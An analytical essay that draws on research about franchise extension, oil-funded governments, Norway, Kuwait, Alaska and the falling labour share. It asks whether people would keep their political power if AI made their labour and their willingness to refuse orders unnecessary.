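### Why elites widened the vote

Early parliaments represented very few people, and historians disagree about why the people who could vote later extended the right to almost everyone else.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of better treatment wouldn't have calmed an angry crowd, because the elite could break it once the crowd went home, whereas the vote was harder to take back. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found some support for this in the Swing Riots. In the 1831 election, places near the riots were more likely to choose politicians who favoured reform, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the following year. But the Act gave the vote mostly to middle-class men, and not to the farm labourers who had rioted.

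Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) think elites could have widened the vote without being threatened. Growing cities needed sewers and clean water, but politicians were winning small electorates with favours. A larger electorate is harder to win that way, so the many members of the elite who wanted sewers had a reason to share the vote. Party rivalry also mattered. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives accepted a much wider electorate than they had planned, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals.

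War helped extend the vote in some countries. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30 in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war.

If human labour were not needed, automated forces would remove the need for conscripts and make revolution less frightening to rulers. Politicians might still compete for votes and want clean water. There is therefore more reason to worry about people losing political power if they gained it mainly because rulers needed conscripts and feared revolution than if they gained it mainly because parties competed for votes.

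Being needed hasn't always protected people from losing the vote. The American South depended on Black labour throughout the late nineteenth century, but its state governments still took the vote away from Black citizens. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Planters could get the work they needed without giving the workers any political say. Economic need therefore gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them.

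### Governments that live on oil

An oil field can fund a government while employing very few people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether this affects democracy, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He then measured fuel exports as a share of the economy and checked whether countries with a higher share had lower scores five years later than expected from their income, religion, previous score and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

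In 1995, fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of the economy in Kuwait and Nigeria. Ross estimated that this degree of reliance lowers a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports, which need far more workers for the same income, didn't lower the score.

Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's negative effect on democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. The tests were crude, but they suggest that oil hinders democracy in other ways besides freeing governments from having to tax people.

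But oil-rich monarchies might have been monarchies even without oil. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture or history. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he admitted in a footnote. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same kind of comparison in 2011, with data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil held back democracy.

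In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They pointed out that only four countries produced significant amounts of oil as late as 1949, and that foreign companies kept most of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. Lall later used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, and his results supported Andersen and Ross.

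The dispute isn't completely over. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, finds some signs of an effect of oil on democracy, but they depend on which other factors the analysis includes. If Andersen and Ross are right, though, the effect depends on who gets the money, so a country could have plenty of oil without harm to its democracy while foreign companies took the profits.

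*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with those of the other oil producers in the sample. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale, and about 13 points above it if the peak came after 1980. Government revenue began to fall about a year after the peak. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive from around the time of the peak, but repression didn't decline until about ten years later.

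This is fairly strong evidence that governments with another source of money listen less to their citizens. Culture can't easily explain the timing, because it doesn't change in the year that oil production peaks. Still, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil, and something else could have happened around the same time in some of them.

People regained influence because oil revenue shrank and governments needed them again. Profits from AI may keep growing, so these results are less encouraging about AI than they look.

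### Norway and Kuwait

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had had a constitution for 155 years and votes for both men and women for more than half a century. It remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Norway seems to fit a pattern. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 oil countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had no oil shock. It finds that oil usually damaged democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Ross estimated that a new oil field does much less harm to democracy in a richer country. In a country of 20 million people, a field producing $10 billion of exports a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

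Norwegian governments put the oil money into a fund that owns shares around the world. It was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a rule that the main parties accept, the government tries to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year.

The example shows that good institutions can handle an enormous income that nobody had to work for. But fuel exports were only about 13 per cent of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 46 per cent of Kuwait's. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and their taxes still pay for much of what the state does. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show whether its institutions would survive if the state didn't need its workers.

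Guyana may become a harder test, since it began producing oil only in 2019 and has very few people relative to its oil. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil hasn't transformed the country's politics as the theory predicts. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence is early, since researchers began citing Norway as a success only after it had had oil for decades.

In Kuwait, the people whose labour is needed most have the fewest rights. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work and can't vote. Most citizens who have jobs work for the government, which could probably manage with far fewer of them, yet citizens get free healthcare and pay no income tax. These benefits don't give them secure political power, however. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

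A government can therefore keep providing for people whose labour it doesn't need, but the Kuwaiti case gives much less reason to think it will keep obeying them.

### Pensioners, and who carries out the orders

Rich democracies already contain millions of pensioners who don't work but have plenty of political influence, which suggests that power doesn't depend on being useful to employers. About three quarters of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. For most years since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent.

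A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can reply that pensioners live among workers the state still needs. Those workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that cut pensions would anger people who could strike or leave. Pensioners can also say they have paid for their benefits. Poor families without work have had less protection. The US Congress ended their guarantee of federal cash assistance in 1996 and hasn't made a comparable cut to pensions since.

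The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show what would happen if almost everybody lived without working, as most pensioners do. They would be nearly the whole electorate, so no politician could win an election by ignoring them, though elections might no longer decide who governed.

An election result has force because officials, judges and soldiers act on it. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Protesters gathered, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the vote to citizens' resistance and to the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police. Machines that followed the president's orders exactly might have cleared the building before the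 vote.

This suggests splitting the premise into two parts, one about work and taxes and the other about people who can refuse orders. People might lose most paid work and still keep their political power if a government needed the help of thousands of people to ignore an election. They could also lose that power while nearly everyone still had a job, if the army and police were among the first institutions to automate. The argument from oil states supports the first part of the premise, whereas the Korean case supports only the second.

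### When labour's share falls from 60 to 5

Income matters too, since people with money can lobby, publish and sue. Kulveit and colleagues put American workers' share of national income at about 60 per cent. If machines did nearly all the work and that share fell to 5 per cent, the other 95 per cent would go to the owners of companies, land, buildings and other capital.

According to the Federal Reserve's figures for 2025, the richest tenth of American households owned a little over two thirds of household wealth and the poorer half about 2.5 per cent. The table assumes that capital income is distributed in the same way as wealth and that this distribution doesn't change. It also assumes, for simplicity, that the same richest tenth earns 40 per cent of all wages and the poorer half 15 per cent. It ignores existing taxes and benefits.

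| Households | Share of wages | Share of capital | Income now | Income after the change | After a 25% tax on capital income, paid out equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 15% | 2.5% | 10.0 | 3.1 | 14.4 |
| Next four tenths | 45% | 30% | 39.0 | 30.8 | 33.1 |
| Richest tenth | 40% | 67.5% | 51.0 | 66.1 | 52.5 |

Each income figure is out of 100 units of output. The poorer half now gets 15 per cent of 60 and 2.5 per cent of 40, which is 9 + 1 = 10. After the change, it gets 15 per cent of 5 and 2.5 per cent of 95, or about 3.1.

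55 units move from wages to capital. If a group earns a share *w* of wages and owns a share *k* of capital, its income changes by 55 × (*k* − *w*), so it gains only if its share of capital is larger than its share of wages. The richest tenth gains as a group, but a well-paid surgeon in that tenth who still owes most of the price of her house would lose heavily.

These are shares of output, and output would probably grow. The poorer half would be as well off as before if the economy became 3.2 times as large, and the next 40 per cent if it became 1.27 times as large. This is consistent with people getting richer while their influence shrinks.

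The table probably also overstates how much the middle group would get, because much of that group's wealth is in houses. The richest tenth owns nearly nine tenths of the shares held by American households. If capital income were divided in proportion to share ownership, the next four tenths would get about 13 units instead of 31.

The tax raises 23.75 units, which are divided equally among everyone. This leaves the poorer half with a larger share than it had at the start. A tax of about 15 per cent would be enough to restore its old share, but restoring the middle group's share would take a tax of about 87 per cent. Middle-income households might therefore oppose the change most strongly, or they might accept a smaller share in exchange for growth.

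With the 25 per cent tax, the poorer half gets about 82 per cent of its income from the state's payment, the kind of dependence Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Tom Davidson expects human owners of capital to keep their money, but most people own too little for that to help them.

Alaska is a small example of a government that doesn't depend on taxing its residents' labour. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore full payments, but through 2025 the dividend stayed below the amount set by the old formula.

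Giving people shares in companies would protect them better than a payment that politicians set every year. They would still rely on courts to enforce their ownership, but a government that wanted to cut their income would have to confiscate property rather than just pass a smaller budget.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the lesson of the oil states to AI. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people produce wealth. If AI produces it instead, those who control the AI will have less reason to pay for schools, healthcare or anything else that keeps the population productive. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) also covers what Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement, in which firms automate junior jobs first and then increasingly senior ones.

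Drago and Laine mostly describe a world in which somebody still has control, unlike Kulveit and colleagues, so their "intelligence curse" is closer to power concentration than to everyone losing power. They want AI that makes individuals more productive and that ordinary people can control, along with institutions closer to ordinary people.

The analogy with oil has some weaknesses. An oil field can't move, so a government can seize or tax it fairly easily, but an AI company may be able to move its profits abroad. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only once governments collected the money. By that logic, AI would strengthen rulers most where they owned or heavily taxed it. In a country where companies kept the profits, the danger would come from the companies, and evidence about oil-funded governments would be of little use in assessing it.

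Oil is also valuable because it is scarce. If many companies sell AI of similar quality, competition will push down its price, and much of the benefit will go to customers. Drago and Laine's remedy relies on something like this. But cheap AI could still replace workers, and the profits might go to whoever owns the chips, electricity and land.

The analogy is also imperfect because most of the badly affected oil states had weak democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, whereas many of the countries furthest ahead in AI are established democracies, with China the main exception. Norway's experience suggests that strong democratic institutions should help. But voters would have to get strong protections into law while they still had the power to do so, and most will probably not feel much urgency while they have jobs.

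### Labour's share so far

Labour's share of output in the United States has slowly begun to move in the direction that Drago and Laine fear. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure covers only businesses outside farming, which is one reason it is lower than the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century.

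AI can't have caused most of the fall in the labour share. The share has dropped by nearly ten percentage points since 2000, and much of that happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Economists have blamed the movement of factory work abroad, the growth of very large companies that need few workers for each dollar of sales, and changes in how statisticians count software. At the average pace since 2000, it would take more than a century for the share to reach 5 per cent.

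Studies of individual workers have found mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford examined American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other jobs, while pay had hardly changed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' hours or earnings two years after ChatGPT's release. The data in both studies predates the much more capable agents of 2026, so it is a better guide to how quickly employers react than to how large the effects will eventually be.

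A fall in labour's share of income wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, since a boom in company profits has the same effect. Researchers would need to show that the share fell faster in industries that had adopted more AI, and that displaced workers didn't earn as much elsewhere.

### Countries worth watching

The best test of the premise would be a democracy that came to rely on machines for most of its revenue while most of its citizens had no paid work. If, twenty years later, elections still changed its government and the government still made concessions to voters that cost it money, the premise would be wrong, or at least much too strong. If, after the change in revenue, such countries became less democratic than similar countries that still relied on workers, the premise would look right.

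Ireland is an early and partial case. More than a quarter of its tax revenue comes from company profits, and ten companies pay over half of that. Most are American multinationals whose profits are very large relative to their Irish workforces. Irish democracy seems healthy, but nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so Ireland doesn't yet show what happens when people's labour is not needed. Researchers could track what happens in places like this as the share of revenue from wages falls.

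Researchers who track employment should also count how many people a government would need in order to ignore an election it had lost. That includes the soldiers and police who would keep protesters away and the officials who would keep following orders. A country could halve that number within a few years by buying automated forces, and its employment figures would barely change.
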